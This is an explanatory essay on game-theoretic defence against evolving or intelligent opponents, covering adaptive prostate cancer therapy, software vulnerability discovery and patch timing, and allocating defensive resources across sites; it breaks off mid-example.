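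*Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches in a mathematical model of a tumour that doctors could stabilise but not cure. Constant treatment at the maximum dose produced the most resistance and the worst quality of life. The Stackelberg strategy, which plans for the cells' evolution, produced the least resistance and the best quality of life. It was bound to give the best quality of life because it is by definition the doctor's best choice. The finding that it also used the lowest dose is more informative, but depends on assumptions such as resistance slowing a cell's growth.

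Physicians rarely know how a tumour will respond. Staňková and colleagues suggest giving short courses of different drugs and measuring how much the tumour shrinks each time, to estimate how many cells resist each drug. Physicians might also use one drug to leave a small, uniform population of resistant cells, then attack those cells with another drug to which they are especially vulnerable. Both methods need frequent, accurate measurements, but physicians often have to wait weeks or months between tests.

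A lower dose is not always better. Staňková and colleagues say that killing as many cells as possible is the best strategy if no cell can evolve resistance to the treatment. As a rough guide from the earlier arithmetic, if the expected number of cells that resist every drug in a combination is one in a million, a high dose will probably kill all the cells. If about 100 resistant cells are already there, killing all the others only removes their competitors.

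### What counts as a stable response

The physician also needs to know which tumours will stay as they are under a given treatment. Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, requires the followers to settle on a mix that no rare mutant can invade. Biologists call this an evolutionarily stable strategy. Let x* be the settled mix, x any alternative, and u(a, b) the average success of a cell of type a when it meets type b. If mutants make up a small enough share ε of the population, the mix is stable when

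(1 − ε)u(x, x*) + εu(x, x) < (1 − ε)u(x*, x*) + εu(x*, x)

The left side is how well the mutants do, and the right side is how well the ordinary cells do. Because the mutants do worse, they die out, and the population returns to x*.

The same treatment may allow more than one stable mix of cells. In the optimistic version of Ganzfried's model, the tumour settles into the mix that is best for the patient, and in the pessimistic version it settles into the worst. The pessimistic version is a precaution, because the cells have no intent to harm the patient. A cautious physician would choose the treatment whose worst stable outcome is the least bad.

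Some games, including one version of rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable mix. Ganzfried assumes that a stable mix exists in the version of the model for choosing drug doses, and mainly computes the optimistic case because it is probably the easiest. A treatment that looks best under those assumptions could still fail if the tumour never settles into a stable mix, or settles into a less favourable one.

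### Adaptive therapy in prostate cancer

Oncologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida have tried this kind of planning on patients. They gave abiraterone to men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing even though treatment had already lowered their testosterone. The drug blocks an enzyme that the body and some of the cancer cells use to make testosterone. Each man took it until his PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the amount of cancer, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped until his PSA returned to its starting level, and began again.

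Each break was meant to let sensitive cells grow back and hold the resistant ones in check. This works only if resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. Whooping cough bacteria without pertactin have this kind of disadvantage, since they outcompete bacteria with pertactin in vaccinated mice but lose to them in unvaccinated mice. In the prostate trial, the researchers could not measure the disadvantage directly, so they estimated it with a model.

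Let S be the number of sensitive cells, R the number of resistant cells, r the growth rate of the resistant cells, and K the number of cells that the tumour's surroundings can support. In a simplified form of the model, the resistant population changes at the rate

rR × (1 − (R + αS)/K)

where α measures how strongly one sensitive cell holds back the resistant population, compared with one resistant cell. The resistant population shrinks whenever R + αS is greater than K. If R is small and α is 2, this requires sensitive cells to fill about half the available capacity. If α is 6, about a sixth is enough. A treatment that kills nearly all the sensitive cells removes this restraint altogether.

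In the first report, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) put the typical time before standard treatment fails at about 16.5 months. From their first 11 patients, they estimated a median of at least 27 months with adaptive treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that this did not show adaptive treatment was better. The 2017 report gave no information about the health of the 16 patients in its main comparison group. It also compared the 11 men with 546 patients in an earlier trial, even though the 11 had joined only after responding well to the drug and the 546 had not yet taken it.

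In *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues accepted that their controls were imperfect. They published data showing that the adaptive group and the 16 comparison patients had similar tumour grades, PSA levels and sites of spread. But doctors had not routinely measured the comparison patients' lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme that Mistry had mentioned as a guide to how long the treatment would work.

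The full results appeared in Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*. Time to progression is the time until scans showed that the cancer had grown or spread.

| | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
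| Patients still without progression | 4 | 0 |

The adaptive group spent 46% of the trial off the drug. These differences are large, but the patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The researchers drew the comparison group from hospital records of patients who met the trial's entry conditions, including a PSA fall of more than half, but had chosen standard treatment. The men who joined the trial may have been healthier in ways the records don't show, and they had more frequent PSA tests. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is not enough to show that adaptive treatment is better.

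The model cannot settle the matter either, because the researchers fitted it to these same patients, and only new patients can test whether it is right. Before the trial the researchers assumed α was about 2, but the patients' data gave about 6. Simulations with the new value suggested that many men had stayed on the drug too long, because the rules required a scan before they could stop. Stopping after a 20% fall in PSA also gave better simulated results than waiting for an 80% fall.

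An earlier randomised trial gives some reason for caution. It compared continuous treatment with treatment that included breaks, in men whose prostate cancer still responded to lowered testosterone, and neither proved superior. Zhang and colleagues argue that this was not a fair test of their idea, because the men first had eight months of treatment and could take a break only if their PSA had fallen to a low level, by which time few sensitive cells would remain. *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, by West, Kim and colleagues, similarly distinguishes fixed schedules from adaptive ones, which follow each patient's tumour. This explanation of the trial's result is plausible, but it too rests on simulations run after the result was known.

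The Moffitt team had planned a randomised trial, but the standard treatment changed when doctors began to use abiraterone earlier in the disease. The team instead began a second adaptive trial, described in *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (2022), in men whose cancer still responds to lowered testosterone. Another trial, ANZadapt, started in the Netherlands and Australia in 2023. According to Salvioli and colleagues, it is repeating the original method with nearly 200 patients. Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues still expected results "in upcoming years" in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (2025).

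### Why doctors can still fall behind

Treating infections early can slow resistance, and researchers pointed out its advantage more than a century ago. But treating people before they feel ill costs more and exposes more of them to side effects, so doctors usually wait for symptoms. Soboleva and colleagues expect similar obstacles for adaptive cancer treatment, which requires more frequent tests and means stopping a drug that still works.

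New drugs can restore the defender's lead for a while, but Kennedy and Read report that new antibiotics are becoming harder and more expensive to develop. They cite estimates that antibiotic resistance adds eight million hospital days a year in the United States, at a cost of about $20 billion. In one study of bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, half of the patients whose strain resisted several drugs died, compared with 24% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because people who catch resistant strains are often already sicker.

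## Intelligent attackers and how they find what defenders missed

An attacker can download a software company's patch the day it comes out and examine it to find the fault it fixes, whereas bacteria meet a new drug only when a doctor gives it to a patient. The attacker can also choose which product to search, how long to spend on it and when to use what he finds, so defenders may work far harder than he does and still fail to stop him.

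### From discovery to installation

Once a manufacturer releases a program with a vulnerability, either a friendly researcher or an attacker may find it first. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares the two cases. A friendly researcher tells the manufacturer, which usually announces the vulnerability and releases a patch at the same time. An attacker writes an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability, and keeps it to himself or shares it with a few associates. The manufacturer then learns of the vulnerability only when a victim notices a break-in or someone else finds it.

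Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards. A patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it, and Rescorla noted that many machines remained vulnerable months after disclosure. He also cited a study in which the total number of break-ins through a vulnerability grew roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. By that rule, half of the break-ins in the first 100 days happen in the first 25, so an owner who waits a month to install the patch is unprotected when break-ins are most frequent.

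### What a patch gives away

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. Suppose the new version checks the length of a password before copying it into memory, and the old version doesn't. The attacker then knows to send an overlong password to any machine that still runs the old version. The manufacturer can't easily prevent this, because anyone who can install the patch can also study it. When Rescorla wrote, he could report only persistent rumours that attackers worked this way.

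Later data on timing fit the rumours. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, studied 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for the security firm Mandiant. Attackers first used 42% of them after a patch was available. They used two within hours of the patch, 12% of the total within a week and another 15% within a month. They may have learned from something other than the patch itself, because manufacturers often publish a description of the fault alongside it and researchers sometimes publish code that exploits the fault. In nine cases, attacks seem to have begun within two days of such code being published. But Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant's analysts found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of its use.

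Attackers also learn from disclosure about faults that their rivals have kept secret. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe Flash Player that a North Korean group was using by September 2017. A Russian group was using it too within eight days of its disclosure, and criminals followed within about a month. In 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a fault in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch, and three more did so after it.

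A patch can therefore increase the total harm for a while. Suppose that 100,000 machines have a secret vulnerability, and that its discoverer breaks into ten of them each month. The manufacturer releases a patch, half of the owners install it, and the publicity makes each unpatched machine 50 times as likely to be broken into. Attackers now break into 250 machines a month. Harm falls below its old level only when more than 98% of the owners have installed the patch.

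### A million bugs and two searchers

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses a made-up example to show why a weak attacker can beat a strong defender. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers, and Brian's job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product with one million bugs, and a tester takes one billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's access to the source code, large staff and help from other governments give him 10 million hours.

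Let N be the number of bugs, M the average time needed to find a particular one, a the attacker's hours and D the defender's. The attacker expects to find

N × a/M = 10⁶ × 10³/10⁹ = 1 bug

The defender's expected total is

N × D/M = 10⁶ × 10⁷/10⁹ = 10,000 bugs

Brian, the defender, has found 1% of the bugs in the pool, so there is a 99% chance that he missed the one found by Paddy, the attacker. Although Brian tested for 10,000 times as long, Paddy can use any bug he finds, and Brian needs to have found the same one to stop him.

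Anderson printed different figures. He wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, which would require 100 million hours of testing. He also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years. With the hours given, the chance by then is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

and Paddy will have found about nine more bugs in the meantime. Brian would need 69 years for an even chance of finding the first one. The slip made Brian look about ten times as effective as he was, so correcting it strengthens the argument. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gave a version that agrees with the corrected arithmetic. There the attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a bug, and a defender who spends even a million hours has very little chance of finding the same one.

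Most bugs are useless to an attacker. If only 1% of bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100,000 hours to find one that does. Anderson suggests that he recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups, and their combined effort would still be only a hundredth of Brian's.

The example makes every bug equally hard to find, which Anderson later called an extreme case. Under that assumption, if Brian doubled his testing hours, Paddy could expect to find only about 1% fewer bugs. If bugs varied as widely in rarity as the k/t model assumes, doubling Brian's testing would roughly halve the rate at which Paddy finds new ones, though Paddy could still win if the program had enough bugs.

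### How often two people find the same fault

Paddy's advantage would also shrink if attackers and defenders tended to find the same bugs. Anderson gives reasons both for and against expecting this overlap. Experienced testers concentrate on recently added code, because most bugs are there, and two people who search the same small area are more likely to find the same bug. But testers also differ in skills and habits, so they tend to find different bugs.

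The best-known evidence comes from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who studied a private group's collection of zero-day exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else would independently discover a given vulnerability was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the whole period of the data, 40% became public. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. The researchers found no sign that severe vulnerabilities, or those in more widely available programs, were likely to disappear sooner.

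A yearly chance of 5.7% is higher than Brian's 1%, but an attacker still has a good prospect of keeping a secret for years. Herr and Ablon (2017) point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the length of the period matters a lot. If the yearly chance stayed at 5.7%, other people would find about 44% of the vulnerabilities within ten years.

The collection was small and may have been unusual. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, warned that the results apply only to similar collections, and that the study compared one private collection with public information when ideally it would have compared several private ones. Two spy agencies might hold many of the same undisclosed vulnerabilities, and public records would not show the overlap.

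Some people who find faults have a reason to leave them unfixed. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have discovered a new way into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency head would also get credit for successful operations against foreigners, but superiors would probably never learn of foreigners' successful attacks on American targets. Brian's 10 million hours help the defence only if he and everyone working with him report what they find.

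### Whether the pool runs out

If defenders kept finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the same version of a program, Paddy should eventually have trouble finding any. Rescorla looked for signs of this in the May 2003 edition of a public vulnerability database.

He first counted the vulnerabilities people found in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, in each quarter after release. None of the four showed a statistically significant fall. He then grouped vulnerabilities from a wider range of programs by the year in which they first appeared. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the one from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even extensive audits had missed faults. For example, several in the original code of SSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, survived into a later version.

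When Rescorla combined 1,391 vulnerabilities, the number found did fall with age. But this was partly because the data covered a limited period. Nobody could yet have found a five-year-old vulnerability in a program released in 2000, for example. He gave the half-life, the time needed to find half of the remaining vulnerabilities, as about two and a half years in one passage and three and a half in another. His fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8 years, or 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year. Depletion at that rate would be a serious problem for Paddy, but this was the most favourable estimate for the defenders, and the data were also compatible with no depletion at all.

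Rescorla could not measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. If more researchers joined the search each year, they could find them at a steady rate even while the pool was shrinking. The data are also more than 20 years old. They provide little evidence that repairs were exhausting the pool, but they do not show that the pool cannot run out.

From these results, Rescorla questioned whether a researcher who finds a hole should disclose it. Let C₁ be the harm from attacks before disclosure, C₂ the harm from attacks after it, and p the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the same hole. If the researcher discloses, the harm is C₂. If he stays silent, the expected harm is p(C₁ + C₂). Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

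p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

p has to be above 91% if secret attacks would do a tenth as much harm as public ones, but only above 20% if they would do four times as much. So the case for disclosure is much stronger for a hole that spies could use against a few very valuable targets.

This calculation leaves out how disclosure affects manufacturers. Anderson reports that security companies often keep quiet about bugs until publicity forces them to release a patch, and that they may do little without the threat of eventual disclosure. Rescorla knew of the argument but found no good data to support it. He limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of fault, and accepted that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

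### Attacks that come before the patch

Time to exploit is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the fault it repairs. It is negative if exploitation came first. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports Mandiant's averages for periods up to 2022, and the two Help Net Security articles report the later ones.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
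|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Help Net Security's article on Mandiant's 2026 findings gives the 63-day figure for 2018 alone. In the article *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) takes the 2025 estimate to mean that attackers now routinely strike before a patch comes out.

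The averages cover only vulnerabilities that Mandiant knows attackers have used, so they leave out faults that companies repaired and nobody ever attacked. A mean of −7 days therefore shows that attackers often had a head start on the faults they went on to use, but not that they find most faults first.

The mean time from patch to first exploitation can also be negative when attackers exploit many of the faults only after the patch. Suppose they first exploit seven faults 20 days before the patch and three faults 30 days after it. The mean is −5 days, but faster patching could have prevented every attack on the last three. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers first exploited 97 before a patch and 41 after it.

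A few extreme cases can also change the mean a lot. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers had exploited 58% of the 60 vulnerabilities in their study before a patch was available, yet the mean for that period was 63 days. They also found that attackers in 2019 were using faults whose patches were many years old. A single fault first exploited nine years after its patch would add about 55 days to the mean of 60 faults. Part of the fall since 2018 may therefore come from fewer such cases.

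Better detection would also lower the mean, because investigators who notice attacks earlier record earlier dates. Google counted 100 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch) in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The mean therefore fell by 12 days between 2023 and 2025 even though there were fewer zero-days in 2025 than in 2023. There is fairly good evidence that defenders have less time, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much faster attackers have become.

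### Making a break-in cost more than it pays

Finding a bug is only Paddy's first step towards getting the list of informers. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. No large system is free of vulnerabilities, so if the saying were true, every large system would be insecure and all defence would be pointless. Gaynor argues that defenders are winning as long as finding a vulnerability and using it undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

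Much useful security work therefore removes no vulnerabilities. A company can run a program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach, so an attacker has to find a second vulnerability to get out. It can also scramble stored passwords, which makes a stolen password file less valuable, and watch for intruders.

A second barrier may help less than it seems to. If the sandbox had as many usable bugs as the program inside it, Paddy would need about 2,000 hours instead of 1,000. Detection can have a larger effect because the risk builds up with every step. Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to reach the list, and each has a 20% chance of alerting someone who can stop him. His chance of success is

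0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Here the attacker has to be perfect. But the calculation assumes that the alarms are independent and that someone responds in time.

Companies have become much faster at noticing intruders over the past decade. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigates, the median time to discovery fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, but rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that victims noticed the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and that the attackers told them in another 14%. Criminals who lock a company's files have to announce themselves to collect a ransom, so the shorter times may partly reflect a change in what attackers want. These figures also leave out break-ins that nobody has noticed.

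Even 14 days can be too slow. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and hand their access to a second group, which may then install ransomware. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

Attackers also adapt to companies' defences. Kutscher reports that as automatic filters improved, the share of intrusions that began with a fraudulent email fell to 6%, and attackers turned to telephone calls, which accounted for 11%. Spies often choose routers and similar equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software. Mandiant found that spies who installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder,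 they no longer have the records of how he got in.

Gaynor's argument applies best to criminals who want a profit and can move on to an easier victim. Paddy wants one particular list and may not care how much money or effort it takes to get it. Gaynor accepts that a defender who prepares for amateurs will be in trouble if the attacker is the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

### Removing a whole class of fault

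Anderson suggested that Brian could defend against Paddy's bug without finding it, because many faults are of the same kind and a single change may remove them all. His example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than will fit and overwrites what lies beside it. An attacker can choose the extra data so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. A new compiler might prevent this throughout a program.

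Suppose that 10,000 of the million bugs affect security and half of these are stack overflows. Removing all the stack overflows doubles the time Paddy needs to find a security bug, from 100,000 hours to 200,000. Brian would have to search for about 69 years to remove half of the security bugs one at a time. If stack overflows made up 90% of the security bugs, removing them would multiply Paddy's time by ten. Removing a whole class of bugs doesn't require knowing where the individual faults are, so it doesn't matter that Brian and Paddy find different ones.

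Stack overflows are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, prevent most of them by checking the program as it runs or by rejecting dangerous code before it runs. A company that writes its new code in such a language avoids adding most of these errors, but its old code remains vulnerable until someone repairs or replaces it.

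Attackers respond by looking for other kinds of fault. Ablon found that protections introduced in about 2007 led exploit writers to switch between overflows in two areas of memory, the stack and the heap. None of the three vulnerabilities Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 was a memory-safety error. Two were failures to check who a user was or what that user was allowed to do. In the third, SharePoint could run an outsider's code while rebuilding data the outsider had sent. Removing a class of fault leaves attackers fewer places to look, but how much it slows them depends on how many easy faults of other kinds remain.

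Anderson also suggested making the part of the system that enforces security small enough for experts to find all its bugs. Researchers had understood this idea by the early 1970s. He doubted that manufacturers would do this soon in commercial products, because it would make work harder for the developers of other programs, whom they want to attract.

### When searching becomes cheap

AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities can make an hour of testing much cheaper for both sides. The table below uses Anderson's example to show roughly what this could do. Paddy's and Brian's hours grow by the same factor, Brian searches first, and the manufacturer repairs everything he finds.

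| Increase in both sides' hours | Bugs Paddy would find without Brian | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs left for Paddy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.05 |

Cheaper searching helps Paddy at first, because most of the bugs he finds are still unknown to Brian. With a hundredfold increase in searching, Brian starts to run out of bugs to find, and with a thousandfold increase, Paddy will probably find nothing. This favours the defence in the long run, but only if no new bugs arrive and Brian has early access to tools as good as Paddy's.

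It also requires an enormous number of repairs. With a hundredfold increase, Brian reports about 632,000 bugs in a year. If the manufacturer can repair only 10,000 of them, it removes 1% of the whole pool of bugs, the same share as before the new tools. Paddy can then use about 99 of the 100 bugs he finds. With a thousandfold increase, he can use about 990. Repair is now the limit, so better search tools give Brian little further help until the manufacturer can work faster or tell which repairs matter most.

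Manufacturers struggled with bug reports long before AI. Anderson joked that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would start ignoring his messages. In his later paper, Anderson cited a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

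AI systems may also help write patches, but the manufacturer still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else, and owners still have to install it. Rescorla recommended wider use of automatic patching to handle installation. He expected it to reduce the harm that follows disclosure, although a fast-spreading attack released soon afterwards could still do a lot of damage.

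## How the best defence depends on the opponent

A defender with a limited budget has to leave some weaknesses alone, and the safe ones to leave depend on the opponent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best policy for defending several sites. Against chance, the defender should concentrate on the sites where each unit of effort reduces expected harm most, whereas against a strategic opponent, the defender should spread effort to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site or sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally among sites.

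### Two sites and 30 units of effort

Suppose that site A can suffer 100 units of damage and site B 60. One unit of effort removes one unit of damage at A or two at B, and the defender has 30 units of effort. Random faults hit each site equally often, while an attacker picks whichever site would suffer more damage.

| Use of the 30 units | Damage left at A | Damage left at B | Average loss from chance | Loss from an attacker |
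|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| All on A | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 81.25 | 37.5 | 59.4 | 81.25 |

Effort is twice as effective at B, so B is the better choice against chance. But if the defender protects only B, an attacker strikes A, where the damage is still 100, and the defender does no better than with no defence. The proportional split comes second against both opponents.

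A defender who mistakes an attacker for chance loses 100 instead of 70, while one who mistakes chance for an attacker loses 65 instead of 50. If q is the probability that the opponent is an attacker, spending everything on B gives an expected loss of 50 + 50q, and spending everything on A gives 65 + 5q, so A is better when q is above one third. *Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026), which used data on school shootings in the United States, similarly found that a plan designed only for strategic attackers is not always the best guide, especially when the attacker is probably not strategic.

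With a larger budget, the defender has to protect both sites against an attacker. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the general rule. Let bᵢ be the damage that site i can suffer, aᵢ the damage that one unit of effort removes there, and θ the most damage that the defender will leave anywhere. Each site with bᵢ above θ gets

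xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ)/aᵢ

units of effort, and the other sites get nothing. The defender chooses the lowest θ that the budget allows. With 30 units, θ is 70 and everything goes to A. With 55 units, θ is 50, so A gets 50 units and B gets 5. Against chance, the same 55 units would go first to B, until no damage was possible there, and the remaining 25 to A.

In this model the attacker chooses a target without seeing the defences, but the rule works just as well if he sees them, because the damage at any site cannot exceed θ. By contrast, spending everything on B works against an attacker only if he wrongly believes that A is the protected site.

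A defender with only one kind of resource never has to take effort away from a site when the budget grows, but a defender who gains a second kind may have to. In an example from the 2012 paper, with its numbers multiplied by 100, site A can suffer 200 units of damage and site B can suffer 100. The defender has one guard, who can remove 100 units at A or 60 at B, and places the guard at A. The defender then gets two cameras, each of which can remove 80 units at A or 20 at B. The best plan is now to move the guard to B and put both cameras at A, which leaves 40 units of possible damage at each site. If the guard stayed at A, the worse-protected site would still face at least 68 units, however the cameras were used.

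### Many targets and many layers

An attacker usually does more harm than chance would, but defence can also be more useful against an attacker. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compared the two threats using expected property losses in ten cities, a few of which accounted for much of the total. Its measure of how much a defence can achieve averaged 53% for these cities against an attacker who chose the most valuable undefended city, and less than 9% against random attacks.

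Defending the most valuable site helps more against a deliberate attacker than against random attacks, which mostly land on undefended sites. Suppose one site can suffer 100 units of damage and 99 others can suffer 10 each. Fully protecting the first site cuts the loss from a deliberate attack from 100 to 10, but it cuts the average loss from a random attack only from 10.9 to 9.9. This advantage depends on having many sites of very unequal value. If all 100 sites were equally valuable, the attacker would move to another one and do the same damage.

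*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) applied the same contrast to places with several layers of protection, such as schools. The best plan against random threats puts more resources into the outer layers than the inner ones. The best plan against a strategic attacker divides resources so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another.

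### An opponent that drifts towards the weaker site

An evolving population also ends up at the weaker site, but takes time to get there. Suppose sites A and B are now two ways a microbe can harm its host, and 1% of the microbes attack A while the rest attack B. The defender puts all 30 units into B, and the ratio of A-attackers to B-attackers then doubles every month.

The loss is 100 multiplied by the share of microbes that attack A. It starts at 1 and reaches 7.5 after three months, 39 after six, and 72 after eight. An intelligent attacker who saw the same defence could cause a loss of 100 on the first day.

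Moving all the effort to A would leave a loss of between 60 and 70, whatever the microbes did. The defender therefore does better to stay with B until about two thirds of the microbes attack A, which takes roughly seven and a half months. After that, moving to A limits the loss but doesn't bring it back to its early level. The defender has gained time to find another treatment, which the microbes cannot prepare for. A defender who stays with B permanently will eventually lose nearly 100, much as they would against an intelligent attacker. This is why a physician who regards a tumour as the follower in a leader-follower game plans the next treatment before the present one fails.

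The time the defender gains depends on how common the A-attackers were at the start. If they had been 30% of the population instead of 1%, they would have reached two thirds in a little over two months.

### Why past failures mislead

Both policies need estimates of possible damage, and the policy against chance also needs estimates of how often each site will be hit. Engineers get such estimates from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that grew out of work on nuclear reactor accidents. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted it for terrorism. People who defended the method recommended a version in which analysts multiply the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do.

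Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that estimates of how likely each attack is can change what the attacker does. A forecast of an earthquake, by contrast, doesn't affect whether it happens. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He would then choose the third, and the attacks that the experts thought most likely would have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might choose whichever attack the defender thought most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then come true.

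Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may know something the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record of two kinds of attack, here called X and Y.

| Attackers | X succeeded | Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

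Y is more likely than X to succeed for both groups. X succeeds about four times as often overall only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that X is more dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences led everyone to switch to Y and each group's success rate with Y stayed the same, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29% to 49%.

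The same statistical mistake is possible with accidents. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have a worse record than its neighbour even though it treats every kind of patient better. An attacker makes the mistake more harmful because he can respond to it by sending his best people to the target the defender has neglected.

The best defence also depends on what the attacker can find out before he acts. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at one port and a 60% chance at another. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port, 200,000 at a partly defended one and 100,000 at a heavily defended one. The defender can defend one port heavily or both partly. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to learn in advance whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from these figures.

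| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend the second port heavily | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on the second port would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether an attack on either port would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses the first port if both attacks would work. If he can learn nothing, he will certainly attack the second port, so heavy defence of that port is best. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, partial defence of both ports is safer, because it never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation, in which the defender picks the plan whose worst plausible result is the least bad.

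They also suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both ports, because he will stay at home if he finds that neither attack would work. But the attacker's better information helps the defender only if failed attacks are themselves very harmful. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker could learn nothing.

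### What estimates can still do

Ezell, who had defended the use of risk assessment for terrorism, replied that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show how other methods would perform on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot use facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample cannot show how often the method goes wrong in practice, or whether other methods do better.

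A defender can estimate what the attacker wants and believes, and use those estimates to predict what he will do. Rios and Rios Insua describe a way to do this in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender writes down a range of plausible values for how much the attacker would gain from each outcome, how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed and which defence he expects. A computer draws one value from each range, finds the best attack for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. If a particular attack is best in 40% of the draws, the defender gives it a probability of 40%.

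In one of their examples, an attempt to hijack an aircraft has a 10% chance of success with undercover marshals on board and an 80% chance without them. The defender values the outcomes as follows, where higher is better.

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

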